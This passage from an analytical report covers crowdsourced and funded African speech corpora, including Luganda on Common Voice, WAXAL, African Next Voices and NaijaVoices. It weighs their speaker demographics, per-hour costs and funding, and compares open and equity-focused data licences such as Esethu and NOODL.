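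The recordings lacked variety in age, dialect and accent, so the team started a second drive in the counties of the Buganda Kingdom, aimed at people over 40. Each county's chief recruited local speakers. The kingdom had its own reason to help because it already had a policy of promoting Luganda.

The second drive seems to have brought in older voices. In figures Makerere's radio team published in 2022, people aged 40 or over had supplied at most 12% of the Luganda recordings for which the speaker's age was known. By release 15 of Common Voice, in 2023, their share was over 18%. It is harder to tell whether the drive reached more rural speakers, because the team doesn't break the recordings down by county or dialect.

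Release 15 contained 582 hours of Luganda, 438 of them validated, from at least 646 people. That is almost twice the 300 hours reported in 2022, and raises Luganda from 27 to 53 hours per million speakers. The current total is probably not much higher, since Luganda isn't among the eight languages that Mozilla named as the fastest-growing in release 26 (June 2026).

### Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania

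Mozilla's 2023 review, which a consultant wrote for the German development agency GIZ, is the fullest comparison of the methods used in the Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda campaigns. GIZ and Mozilla had supported all three campaigns. The consultant interviewed 12 staff, organisers and contributors, but no ordinary Luganda contributors, so the review is more useful for learning what organisers tried than how volunteers felt about it.

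In Rwanda, people gather on the last Saturday of each month for *umuganda*, communal work such as building roads and schools. The start-up Digital Umuganda presented voice recording as another form of *umuganda*, and teachers recruited their pupils. More than half of the early recordings were rejected because of background noise, bad microphones or misuse of the record button. In response, organisers ran short training sessions, held smaller events and began checking clips while people were still recording. Listeners have rejected only 13% of the clips in the current collection.

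The Swahili campaign worked through universities in Kenya and Tanzania and through religious groups in Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Local recruiters received a fee and an allowance for events. In all three campaigns, most people joined because they knew somebody already taking part, and mass advertising alone didn't necessarily bring in more people.

Mbogho's team had a one-year grant and paid its contributors small stipends. It also employed 12 fluent speakers on monthly salaries to recruit people they knew, contribute material and correct the text. The team calls this "selective" crowdsourcing because it chose contributors for their command of the language.

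| Language | Hours recorded | Share approved | Speakers | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda (2023) | 582 | 75% | 646 | 54 minutes |
| Kinyarwanda (2026) | 2,384 | 84% | 1,181 | 121 minutes |
| Swahili (2026) | 1,064 | 37% | 1,518 | 42 minutes |
| Kidaw'ida | 56 | Not reported | 24 | 140 minutes |
| Kalenjin | 92 | Not reported | 41 | 135 minutes |
| Dholuo | 120 | Not reported | 44 | 164 minutes |

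The Kenyan project collected a lot of speech for languages of this size. Kidaw'ida has about half a million speakers, so its 56 hours come to 112 hours per million speakers, more than twice the rate for Luganda. But those 56 hours contain only 24 voices for training a recogniser.

### Finding and writing sentences

Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues collected text in two ways. For the first, they wrote 40,000 English sentences and had language experts translate them into Luganda, Acholi, Lumasaba, Runyankole-Rukiga and Swahili. To avoid copyright problems, they used sentences from newspapers, Wikipedia and other sources only as prompts for new ones. For example, "Ebola outbreaks are common in DRC" became "There is an outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Uganda". Translation software can learn from these sentences because each sentence exists in all six languages.

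The team also gathered 400,000 written sentences in Luganda, 200,000 in Swahili and about 40,000 in each of the other three languages. Some came from storybooks, teachers' guides, radio transcripts and Bible translations. The team asked linguists and other native speakers to write more, and some of them wrote on paper.

The Luganda text has uses beyond Common Voice. The team labelled 20,000 sentences by topic, using 14 topics such as health and land, and trained software to do the same. This could help radio monitoring analysts, who need to group transcripts by subject. The best model scored 0.98 out of 1, but that may be too high. The team copied sentences from the rarer topics to balance the data, apparently before setting aside the test sentences. If so, some of the test sentences were also in the training data.

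Sunbird AI built SALT, its collection of 25,000 translated sentences, with Makerere University and Kenya's Maseno University. Each sentence has the same identifier in every language, so a developer can match a Swahili recording to the Acholi text of the same sentence and train software to translate speech. Luganda, Acholi, Lugbara, Ateso, Runyankole and Ugandan English have both everyday and studio recordings. Swahili has only studio recordings, and Lusoga, Rutooro and Igbo have only text.

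Kinyarwanda organisers got 71% of their 1.4 million sentences from nine partner sources, according to the datasheet in Mozilla's March 2026 release. The GIZ review recommends asking news agencies for old articles, which they can no longer sell.

#### Copied sentences

Some contributors to the Luganda text copied sentences from existing works instead of writing their own. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues attribute this partly to a wish to earn more. Copying can put copyrighted text into a collection that the organisers have promised is free to use. Copying is also hard to detect. The team's software compared each new sentence with those already in the database, so it could catch repeats but not a sentence copied from a novel for the first time.

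The team responded by combining payment with public recognition, which it says attracted more genuine contributors. It doesn't report how many copied sentences it found before or after the change. The Kenyan project had a similar problem when some contributors wanted to use the Bible, because most Kenyan translations are under copyright. Mbogho's team told them to take ideas from it and write something new.

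#### The Yogera app

Other authors were willing to share their work but wanted credit, which Common Voice can't guarantee because it requires them to give up all rights. Makerere built its own app, Yogera, to accept text on other terms. As on Common Voice, people can record sentences and check clips. The team also hoped a phone app would be easier to use than the website.

The app gives Luganda speakers more to read, but it doesn't help detect copying. It also divides the collection, since recordings of text under a more restrictive licence can't simply go into Common Voice. Developers who want all the Luganda speech have to deal with two sets of licence terms.

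### Who doesn't get recorded

The age gap is much wider in Kinyarwanda than in Luganda. Of the Kinyarwanda clips with a known age, 86% come from people under 30 and only 2% from people aged 40 or over. Nobody gave an age of 60 or more. Men recorded 57% of all the Kinyarwanda clips and women 33%, and the rest don't specify a gender. In Luganda, women recorded slightly more than men.

Age data can also be wrong. In Nakatumba-Nabende's figures for Luganda, people in their nineties supplied ten times as much speech as people in their eighties, although the paper gives the contributors' ages as 18 to 80. The most likely explanation is that somebody chose the wrong age on the form.

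The method excludes many people because volunteers have to read sentences from a screen fairly quickly. This is hard for people with dyslexia or poor sight, and normally impossible for the quarter of Ugandans aged 10 and over who can't read. People who can't read are among those who most need a voice service, but developers would be training it on the speech of people who can.

Poor internet access prevents others from taking part. Organisers held events at universities with Wi-Fi and lent people devices, but in remote areas they had to use mobile hotspots. Some events lost recordings when the connection failed. The GIZ review recommends a version of Common Voice that works offline.

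### Clips that nobody has approved

The Swahili collection has gained speakers but not validated hours, the part that most developers would use. In 2023 it had 1,103 speakers and 393 validated hours. By March 2026 it had 1,518 speakers and 392 validated hours, according to Mozilla. The total number of hours fell from 1,119 in September 2025, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, to 1,064 six months later, although the number of clips rose by about 5,000. Mozilla probably changed how it measures or counts the recordings, so total hours aren't a reliable measure of progress either.

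Contributors find checking duller than recording, and it takes more of their time because at least two people have to hear every clip. The GIZ review recommends a small team of trained checkers. For Swahili, the job would be manageable, since two people each listening for 40 hours a week could get through all 672 unapproved hours in about 17 weeks. Pauses between clips would add time, but listeners have already rejected some of those hours, which leaves less to check.

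### Stilted sentences

Readers skipped some Luganda sentences more often than others, partly because of grammatical mistakes, so those sentences had few recordings. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues also found sentences that met every written rule but were hard to understand, sometimes because the team had altered an older text or because the language had changed between generations. Reviewers tended to miss these problems until people tried to read the sentences aloud.

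Text copied automatically from websites can be worse. One of the five sample sentences in the Kinyarwanda datasheet appears to be a string of unconnected words with capitals in odd places. Organisers now use software to remove duplicates and split up paragraphs, and have people check the meaning.

Even with better sentences, contributors are still reading aloud. Common Voice therefore has a second collection, in which people answer questions in their own words and the answers are transcribed afterwards. *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) includes 11.7 hours from 27 speakers of Chiga (also called Rukiga), a language of western Uganda. The previous release, *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 2.0*, lists 120 prompts for the language.

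This collection is growing slowly. The June 2026 release added 28.7 hours of spontaneous speech across all languages, compared with 598 hours of read speech. Other projects, such as WAXAL, ask people to describe pictures instead.

### Volunteers and paid workers

The Kinyarwanda collection has almost stopped growing. It had 1,714,218 clips in December 2025, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, and 1,714,228 in March 2026, a gain of about 50 seconds of speech. Organisers may have finished, since the collection has passed two targets in the GIZ review, 2,000 validated hours and 1,000 speakers, but it still lacks older voices.

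Mbogho and colleagues saw enthusiasm fade much earlier, within a one-year project. Initial excitement about Kidaw'ida didn't necessarily make people willing to keep contributing. The team concludes that large collections need to pay contributors reasonably.

Volunteers have many reasons to take part besides money. The three campaigns in the GIZ review offered talks on artificial intelligence, computer lessons, certificates, competitions and the company of other people. A volunteer campaign can also gather many more voices. The Luganda campaign had 646 speakers, compared with 24 to 44 for each of the Kenyan languages, though Luganda also has far more speakers overall and its campaign ran for longer. Volunteers can also be rewarded with academic credit. Mbogho and colleagues cite Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, whose members labelled names and places in about 30,000 sentences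 without pay and became co-authors of the resulting paper.

Awarding prizes for the number of clips people record can lower the quality of the recordings, and only the top few contributors get anything for their work. The GIZ review warns that contributors could be exploited if competing for a small prize becomes the main reason to take part, and advises organisers to watch for this. A stipend is fairer to people who contribute steadily but never finish in the top three, and it makes it easier for people who can't afford to work unpaid to take part.

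No one has compared paid and unpaid collection in the same language, and none of the three accounts gives a cost per hour of approved speech. But the problems they describe suggest where money would help most. Recording for an hour at a sociable event suits volunteers, provided someone covers their internet costs. Checking hundreds of hours of clips or correcting thousands of sentences is closer to a job, and campaigns that relied on volunteers for it fell behind.

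### A Luganda voice from donated recordings

Volunteers made these recordings mainly for speech recognition, but developers have also used them to build synthetic voices. Sunbird AI trained an early Luganda voice on 15,000 Common Voice clips from women aged 20 to 49. The voice was intelligible but noisy, because the model had learned to reproduce the background noise in the recordings.

Kagumire and Katumba tried to improve on it by using recordings of six women with similar intonation. After cleaning the recordings, they used software to estimate the quality of each clip on a five-point scale and kept those above 3.5. They asked ten native speakers to rate how natural the finished voice sounded, also out of five. For comparison, they built voices from the recordings of just one and just two of the six women.

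| Voice | Training speech | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird's earlier voice | 15,000 clips | 2.50 |
| One woman | 8.1 hours | 3.13 |
| Two women | 10.2 hours | 3.22 |
| Six women | 19.0 hours | 3.55 |

Kagumire and Katumba credit the improvement to the careful choice of speakers and the cleaner recordings. But the 2.50 comes from an earlier study of a different type of model, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The comparison between one, two and six women is fairer, but the voice built from six women was also trained on more than twice as much speech as the voice built from one. The results therefore don't show whether six similar speakers are better than one speaker with the same 19 hours of recordings.

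Other developers can now use the selected clips. *A curated crowdsourced dataset of Luganda and Swahili speech for text-to-speech synthesis* describes over 19 hours of Luganda and 15 hours of Swahili, spoken by six women in each language. The dataset's developers chose the speakers by ear, then checked the choice by measuring pitch and other features of the sound.

One weakness of the Luganda voice comes from its training text, so better recordings wouldn't fix it. Kagumire and Katumba replaced the letter ŋ with *ng* in that text, as Makerere's radio team had done for its recogniser. The voice therefore has to predict from the rest of the text whether *ng* stands for ŋ or for the separate *ng* sound.

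## What have the large shared corpora added?

Companies and foundations have paid for up to 34,000 hours of African speech since 2021, according to the largest reported totals for WAXAL, African Next Voices and NaijaVoices. These projects have collected far more unscripted speech than volunteer campaigns did. But much of the audio has no transcript, very little of it comes from older speakers, and the organisers have mostly chosen widely spoken languages.

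### WAXAL

Google started WAXAL in January 2021, and its partners finished recording in March 2024. Makerere University and the University of Ghana each recorded five languages for speech recognition. Digital Umuganda, the start-up behind the Kinyarwanda campaign, covered nine more, some of them with Addis Ababa University.

Speakers described pictures on 50 or more topics, for at least 15 seconds each. One drawback is that these descriptions probably include few questions or sums of money, both of which come up in calls to health or payment services.

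Diack and colleagues report that checkers rejected 5.1% of the raw recordings because of noise, a cut-off ending or a description that didn't fit the picture. Paid local experts then transcribed 10–17% of the audio. The second transcriptions differed from the first in 4.8% of characters. Comparing the two can reveal one person's slips but not mistakes that both people make, such as a shared misspelling.

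Diack and colleagues report that community members worked in pairs to make the recordings for the synthetic voices. The pairs wrote scripts of 10,000 to 20,000 words and took turns reading and recording. Some members used project money to build their own recording boxes.

Google has published three sets of figures for WAXAL:

| Source | Languages | Total hours | Transcribed hours | Studio hours |
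|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, February 2026 | 21 | Over 11,000 | 1,250 | Over 20 |
| Second announcement, March 2026 | 27 | – | 1,846 | Over 565 |
| Latest paper | 27 | About 14,100 | 2,340 | 247 |

Google's *Introducing WAXAL* lists no Ethiopian languages. The corpus now has five, each with 180 to 200 hours of training speech, which would account for most of the growth in transcribed hours. Those five and Baoulé, a language of Côte d'Ivoire, also bring the number of languages from 21 to 27, if Fante counts as part of Akan. News reports from the launch, such as Nairametrics' *Google launches WAXAL AI speech project in 21 African languages* (2026), still give the February figures.

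The drop in studio speech from 565 to 247 hours is harder to explain. The team may have removed duplicates or recordings that didn't match their scripts, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

### African Next Voices

African Next Voices began as three national projects, led by Maseno University in Kenya, the charity Data Science Nigeria and the University of Pretoria in South Africa. The Gates Foundation supplied most of the money and Meta some of the rest. According to *Omnilingual ASR*, the project ultimately aims for tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages.

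The Kenyan team recorded Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali. The Nigerian team recorded Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, and a partner in Mali added Bambara. The South African team recorded seven languages. Across the project, speakers talked about everyday life, health, money and farming.

In September 2025, Semafor reported a total of 9,000 hours in 18 languages. Marivate and colleagues list only 17. Among the South African languages, their list includes Sepedi where the published dataset has Xitsonga, and counting both would give 18.

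A later review by Lanfrica, which catalogues African language resources, found more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages and seven countries. Lanfrica calculated its figures from the files and their metadata rather than the teams' own reports, according to *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level* by Way With Words, a speech data company that worked on the South African part. Kenya and South Africa have about 3,000 hours each, so the other 12,000 must come from Nigeria, Mali and the countries that joined later. Spontaneous speech makes up at least 71% of the data, but people aged 50 and over supplied only 2.4% of the hours.

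#### The Kenyan part

The Kenyan team tried hard to avoid that imbalance. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes quotas of at least 15% for each of five age groups, which should have made at least 45% of the speakers 40 or older. But among the 4,677 contributors, fewer than 9% of those who gave their age were over 40. Nearly two-thirds of all contributors had post-secondary education, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school.

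Part of the reason is practical. The recording app often failed on older, cheaper phones, and poor connections in rural areas delayed uploads. Many people were also reluctant to give an ID or phone number, or expected cash as soon as they finished recording. The team had more success when respected local people did the recruiting.

Contributors answered questions or talked about pictures for up to 90 seconds. The organisers asked them not to open with phrases like "In this photo", which would otherwise have filled the corpus. The organisers expected farm advice to be an important use, so they aimed for 40% of the recordings to be about farming. Farming makes up about 37% of the hours.

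Developers may be able to use much less than the published total. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes an outside team's attempt to train on the Kenyan recordings. Wanzare and colleagues report 754 hours of Kikuyu and 723 of Dholuo, but the outside team had 213 and 244 hours after removing clips with missing audio, empty transcripts or excessive length. Wanzare's team had also transcribed only 60% of the spontaneous Dholuo speech.

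The clips the outside team kept averaged about six seconds in Kikuyu and eight in Dholuo. In the original corpus, read clips average six seconds and spontaneous ones 45 to 65. Unless the team cut long recordings into pieces, most of what it kept was read speech, although over three-quarters of the corpus is spontaneous. A team whose software accepts longer clips could probably use much more of the corpus.

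CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* describes similar problems with about 140 hours of Kikuyu. Some clips had no text, letters such as ũ were encoded in two different ways, and the transcripts contained unexplained tags for pauses and code-switching. Wanzare's transcribers used the same tags, so this was probably the same corpus. Fixing these faults costs much less than re-recording the speech.

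### Swivuriso, the South African part

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes how the South African team recruited speakers through online campaigns, community groups and universities. Applicants recorded a short language test and went through an identity check, including face verification, to reduce fraud. Those who passed signed a contract and recorded at home in sessions of up to 20 minutes. Language teams reviewed every recording before trained transcribers wrote it out.

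The language teams, usually of three people, wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in each language instead of translating them from English. They tried to draw out questions, commands and exclamations as well as statements. For example, when they asked about someone's favourite fruit, they also asked why the person liked it. For the read speech, the project used a farming magazine, a government newspaper, Wikipedia and manuals for goat keepers. Farming and health each make up about 18% of the hours.

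| Language | Hours | Speakers | Hours per speaker | Clips from under-30s | Clips from people aged 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 503 | 482 | 1.0 | 56% | 2.9% |
| isiXhosa | 504 | 480 | 1.1 | 52% | 2.2% |
| Sesotho | 504 | 480 | 1.0 | 64% | 2.8% |
| Setswana | 502 | 487 | 1.0 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Xitsonga | 500 | 198 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.8% |
| Tshivenda | 251 | 104 | 2.4 | 80% | 1.6% |
| isiNdebele | 252 | 104 | 2.4 | 60% | 0% |

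The team planned for each person to record about an hour, but in the three languages at the bottom of the table it relied on fewer people who each recorded much more. The isiNdebele figures may be targets rather than real counts, because they split exactly in half by gender and exactly 60 to 40 between people in their twenties and people in their thirties.

For the same amount of training data, Swivuriso hasn't clearly produced better recognisers than older South African data. The team fine-tuned two models on about six hours per language from each corpus. The models' word error rates were 38% and 45% with Swivuriso, and 36% and 41% with NCHLT's read speech. The team probably tested each model on clips from its own corpus, in which case the Swivuriso test was harder. The new corpus's main advantages are its size and its spontaneous speech. With much more training on the full corpus, the best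 model reached a word error rate of 15%.

### NaijaVoices

NaijaVoices consists entirely of read speech, but its organisers avoided the usual shortage of text by having people write new sentences. *The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, Awobade and colleagues, 2025) describes how 144 writers, 48 each for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, worked through 100 themes. For a theme on traditional ways of counting, writers asked elders in their communities. Two reviewers checked each batch. The writers produced 645,000 different sentences, enough that the organisers didn't need religious texts or translations.

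Paid facilitators then found speakers in their own communities, explained the project and sat with them while they used the recording app. This made it possible to record over 5,000 people in three months. Most speakers read 240 sentences each. Another 105 people read at least 6,000 each for synthetic voices. Their recordings make up about a third of the 1,838 hours.

Personal recruitment didn't bring in many older people either. Only 8.4% of the speakers were 30 or over, while about a quarter were aged 6 to 17. Such a large share of young speakers is unusual and could help developers build reading tools for schoolchildren.

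### What an hour costs

Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* and iAfrica both report that a $2.2 million Gates grant supported the first 9,000 hours of African Next Voices. Dividing one by the other gives

$2,200,000 / 9,000 ≈ $244 per hour

The true cost was probably higher, because this figure leaves out Meta's contribution and any staff time or equipment the universities provided. The $2.2 million may also be only one of several Gates grants to the project. Some of the 9,000 hours have no transcript, so $244 is not the cost of a transcribed hour. If every developer kept as small a share of the recordings as the outside team did with Kikuyu and Dholuo, a usable hour would cost about $720 to $870.

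In Kenya, Wanzare and colleagues paid speakers $16 for each approved hour, transcribers $38 and transcript reviewers $27. If all three rates are per hour of audio, they add up to $81, a third of the $244. The rest would have to cover everything else, including staff, software, training, travel and rejected recordings.

Read speech may not be much cheaper than spontaneous speech, even though it needs no transcription. The Kenyan team found that an hour of approved recordings takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, and it paid about eight cents for each new sentence. Writing them would cost roughly $62 to $77, about the same as the $65 for transcribing and reviewing an hour of spontaneous speech. Organisers can save money by using existing texts or having several people read each sentence.

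Volunteer collection also costs money. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages* reports a $3.4 million investment in East Africa by the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments. Spread over the 1,646 hours of Swahili and Luganda in the releases described earlier, that would be about $2,070 an hour. But the money probably paid for more than recordings, and volunteers had made some of the recordings before it arrived, so the comparison doesn't show that paid collection is cheaper.

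### LINGUA Africa

The newest funding programme gives smaller sums to many more organisations. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the Masakhane research network, launched LINGUA Africa in May 2026 with Microsoft, Google's charity Google.org and the Gates Foundation. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 plus free cloud computing, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). At $244 an hour, each grant would buy about 200 to 1,000 hours of speech.

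LINGUA Africa received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, and the organisers announced 26 winners in Lagos in August (Brittle Paper, *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa*, 2026). Some winners get computing but no cash, according to Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*. The programme also pays for models and working services, so it won't produce 26 new corpora.

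Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Organisations based in Africa run 21 of them. Three projects include Luganda. Makerere University will record speech about the health of mothers and children in Luganda, Acholi, Dholuo, Dinka and Juba Arabic. Crails, an American company, is building a corpus of Luganda medical speech, and a university in the United Arab Emirates is including Luganda in a farm advice project. Other projects will collect Krio in Sierra Leone and Tanzanian Sign Language.

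### Who chooses the languages

The Kenyan team chose its five languages to represent each of the country's language families and reach as many speakers as possible. That is a sensible use of limited money, but it leaves out most of Kenya's more than 60 languages. Wanzare and colleagues cite a survey that found no public digital resources for more than 50 of them.

LINGUA Africa lets applicants propose languages, but its funders help pick the winners. Swahili appears in five of the 26 projects and Hausa in four, but a few projects cover much smaller languages, including one for Tjwao and Doma. In January 2026, the Masakhane hub also invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages (HapaKenya, *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI*, 2026).

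Smaller languages more often get small collections. Lanfrica and NaijaVoices, with support from Meta, have created datasets in 11 languages, including Bube, Karon and Urhobo. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists others, including Ekpeye folktales and everyday Obolo conversations. These are valuable records of the languages, but a few gigabytes of audio usually isn't enough to train a good speech recogniser.

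More than nine in ten African languages had no speech data in the 2025 surveys, and the corpora described here are too few to have changed that much. CLEAR Global concludes that current investment is unlikely to be enough for most of the continent's 2,300 or so languages. At $244 an hour, a basic corpus of 50 hours in each of 2,000 languages would cost about $24 million, but the real cost would be much higher because each new language needs its own transcribers, reviewers and spelling rules. In a language with a few thousand speakers, it may be impossible to find enough people to do this work.

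### When the grants end

The Gates Foundation has helped fund African Next Voices, LINGUA Africa and Common Voice's work in East Africa, so a change in its priorities would affect many projects. Its grants also have end dates. Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records $4,998,785 for language models and tools over 40 months, which funds Masakhane's work until about the end of 2028. In March 2024, Makerere received an 18-month grant of $249,400 for a speech recognition benchmark (Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024)).

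Published recordings remain available after a grant ends because other people have copies, but work to improve them is more likely to stop. At the Kenyan rates, transcribing and reviewing WAXAL's 11,760 untranscribed hours would cost about $760,000. Correcting faulty transcripts and recruiting older speakers would also need new money. Google says it will keep expanding WAXAL, but that depends on the company's plans.

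Governments could provide steadier support, and Senegal's has made a start. In October 2026 its partners announced 210 hours of annotated speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, 150 for recognition and 60 for synthetic voices. They have put the recordings online with models trained on them. The telecommunications ministry worked with the organisation AI Hub Sénégal and the French embassy, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026), so even this collection relied partly on a foreign partner.

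## Who should control and profit from recorded voices?

A foreign company that trains a product on Luganda recordings may owe the speakers nothing, a credit or a negotiated payment, depending on the licence. The licences for Common Voice, WAXAL and Swivuriso require no payment. Two newer licences, both written in Africa, are meant to make rich companies pay, but nobody seems to have reported a payment under either. Licences also do little to stop people copying a speaker's voice.

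### The case for open data

Small teams need free data most, because they can't afford to record their own. The first African Next Voices recordings cost roughly $244 an hour. At that rate, 50 hours of Luganda would cost about $12,200, which a large company can easily pay but a student in Kampala can't. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that African language researchers rely heavily on using and resharing existing data. GIZ's *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025) reviews 180 datasets, most of them openly licensed, and credits that openness with fostering innovation.

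Copying data doesn't use it up, so a British company can download a Luganda corpus without depriving a Ugandan start-up of it. The company may also build a service for Luganda speakers that nobody else would have built. Open licences also save time, because a developer who combines ten corpora doesn't have to negotiate with ten owners. Some supporters of openness therefore objected that the new licences would restrict access to a shared resource, according to *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), a review that Mozilla commissioned.

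### The case for charging rich companies

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025) make the best-developed argument for charging. They argue that identical licence terms produce unequal results when one user has money, computers and staff and the other is still applying for a grant. The richer company reaches the market first, and the local one may never catch up. In *The NOODL license*, Omino warns that African developers end up "relegated to data collectors".

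Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story in which researchers in several countries create language data for 20 African languages, and their funder releases it with no restrictions. A technology giant then builds a translation tool that the contributors can't afford. The story draws on the authors' conversations with African researchers, but it names no real company or product, so it shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does.

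Okorie and Omino also cite a South African Constitutional Court case about copyright and blind readers. The court held that the law can't apply the same permission requirement to everyone when it burdens some people much more than others. They apply this reasoning to open data, but the comparison is imperfect because the court removed a burden from disadvantaged people, whereas their licence places a new one on advantaged users.

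Lelapa AI, a South African company, similarly complains that AI giants have used African language data freely without reinvesting in the communities that created it, according to ITWeb. Outside Africa, the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media reached the same view earlier. Its licence states that by simply open-sourcing their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally", as Tarkowski reports.

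The dispute depends partly on whether open data has helped African developers more than it has helped their foreign competitors, a factual question that neither side has answered.

### One product under five licences

Suppose a British company trains a speech recogniser on a Luganda corpus and sells it to call centres in Uganda. A Ugandan start-up wants to do the same. Their rights would depend on the licence:

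| Licence | Real dataset that uses it | British company | Ugandan start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Common Voice | May sell, owes nothing | The same |
| CC BY | WAXAL, Swivuriso | May sell, must give credit if it shares the recordings | The same |
| CC BY-NC-ND | Makerere radio | May not sell without separate permission | The same |
| Esethu | ViXSD (isiXhosa) | Must pay | May sell without paying |
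| Nwulite Obodo | DhoNam (Dholuo) | Must first provide a benefit that the data's owner chooses | Pays nothing, but accounts differ on whether it may sell in Uganda |

The first three are standard licences from the organisation Creative Commons. Under CC0, the owner gives up all copyright. CC BY requires people who share the material to name its source and mention any changes. But a company may keep the recordings on its own computers and sell only access to the finished recogniser. If it never shares the recordings, CC BY would bring the speakers no more than CC0. Lawyers haven't settled whether a trained model counts as a modified version of the recordings.

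CC BY-NC-ND bans commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. It would stop the British company, but also the Ugandan start-up. NaijaVoices uses CC BY-NC-SA, which also bans commercial use but lets people share modified versions on the same terms.

Some countries allow copying for machine learning without the owner's permission, at least in certain circumstances. A company there may not need a licence, so it could avoid all these bans.

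#### Esethu

According to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, the company's Esethu licence lets African organisations use the data commercially, while non-African companies pay. Those payments are meant to fund more local recordings, which could attract more paying users.

#### Nwulite Obodo

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024. The name is Igbo and refers to developing a community. Users in any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income pay nothing. Other users must provide a benefit before they use the data, which can be money, access to computers, training or a joint project. Anyone who shares a modified version must do so under the same licence.

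The British company must provide the benefit before it uses the recordings, so it couldn't avoid doing so by keeping them private, as it might avoid giving credit under CC BY. But the licence doesn't specify the benefit, so the company has to negotiate it with the owner, as would a university student in Britain.

A user's country is also only a rough guide to wealth. Tarkowski points out that Chinese companies count as users from a developing country, although some are among the world's largest AI developers. A Ugandan student living in Manchester apparently doesn't qualify, because CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* describes the favoured user as both a citizen and a resident of a developing country. (CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, helped to develop the licence.) Esethu would charge Chinese companies, and it would also charge a small team in Bangladesh.

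Accounts of NOODL conflict on whether the Ugandan start-up could sell its product at home. Okorie and Omino state that users in developing countries may sell products only outside Africa and the developing world. CIPIT repeats this, but its footnote cites an explanatory document, not the licence. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, the licence would defeat much of its own purpose, because the start-up couldn't sell its product in Uganda, while the British company apparently could once it had provided a benefit.

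### Have the new licences changed anything?

In April 2026 Tarkowski described NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset. That dataset is DhoNam, a collection of Dholuo speech from Maseno University in Kenya. Its creators held workshops where contributors chose the licence.

By then, at least three small collections on Mozilla's website also used NOODL:

- Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) has over 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda, all in English so far.
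- Mozilla Data Collective's *Mada Narratives* (2026) contains 17 transcribed stories in a language of Cameroon.
- Mozilla Data Collective's *FUB-Narratives* (2025) contains transcribed stories, hymns, riddles and poems in Fulfulde.

All three add their own terms restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes. These terms exclude African start-ups as well as foreign companies, and leave little commercial use that anyone could charge for.

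Enforcement is untested. Okorie and Omino accept that the owner of a public dataset may be unable to trace people who break the terms. It is hard to tell from a finished recogniser which recordings were used to train it. Okorie and Omino suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Neither they nor Tarkowski report a payment or a legal case under NOODL, and Lelapa AI doesn't appear to have published any income from Esethu.

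#### Competing with free data

A company has little reason to pay more for a corpus than it would cost to record a similar one, which is about $12,200 for 50 hours at the rate above. If a similar corpus is free, the company may pay nothing. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ViXSD improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. But ViXSD has only nine hours of isiXhosa from eight speakers, while Swivuriso has 504 hours under CC BY, so a company that dislikes Esethu's terms has an obvious alternative.

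Luganda has the same problem, because WAXAL and Common Voice are both free for commercial use. A paid licence would provide more bargaining power where a language has no free corpus, or where the recordings are hard to replace, such as calls to a health line.

Some of the people behind the new licences also worked on Swivuriso. Okorie is one of its authors, and its first author, Vukosi Marivate, co-founded Lelapa AI. Marivate and colleagues write that they chose CC BY because they wanted openness, but that the choice also showed them the shortcomings of standard licences. Funders may also limit the choice of licence. According to Tarkowski, Okorie says that funders of African data typically require CC0 and should give their grantees more freedom.

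#### Mozilla's new distribution site

Since October 2025, Mozilla has distributed Common Voice only through its Data Collective, where organisations can publish datasets on their own terms. Before then, developers could also download it from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing data and models. They now need a Mozilla account. Common Voice is still under CC0, but people who download it must agree not to try to identify the speakers.

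One of NOODL's main weaknesses is that it is hard to trace who has a dataset. Requiring an account could make this easier, but it can't control copies that people downloaded earlier or show whether a company used a download to train a product.

### What people were paid

No income has been reported from the new licences, so speakers' earnings have depended on what projects paid them when they recorded. Of the large projects described here, only Kenya's part of African Next Voices has published rates. It paid speakers $16 per approved hour, about 7% of the average cost of $244 per hour across African Next Voices as a whole. It paid transcribers $38. If that rate covers an hour of audio, which takes eight hours to transcribe, they earned $4.75 per hour of work.

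Other projects describe their pay only in general terms:

| Project | What it has published about pay |
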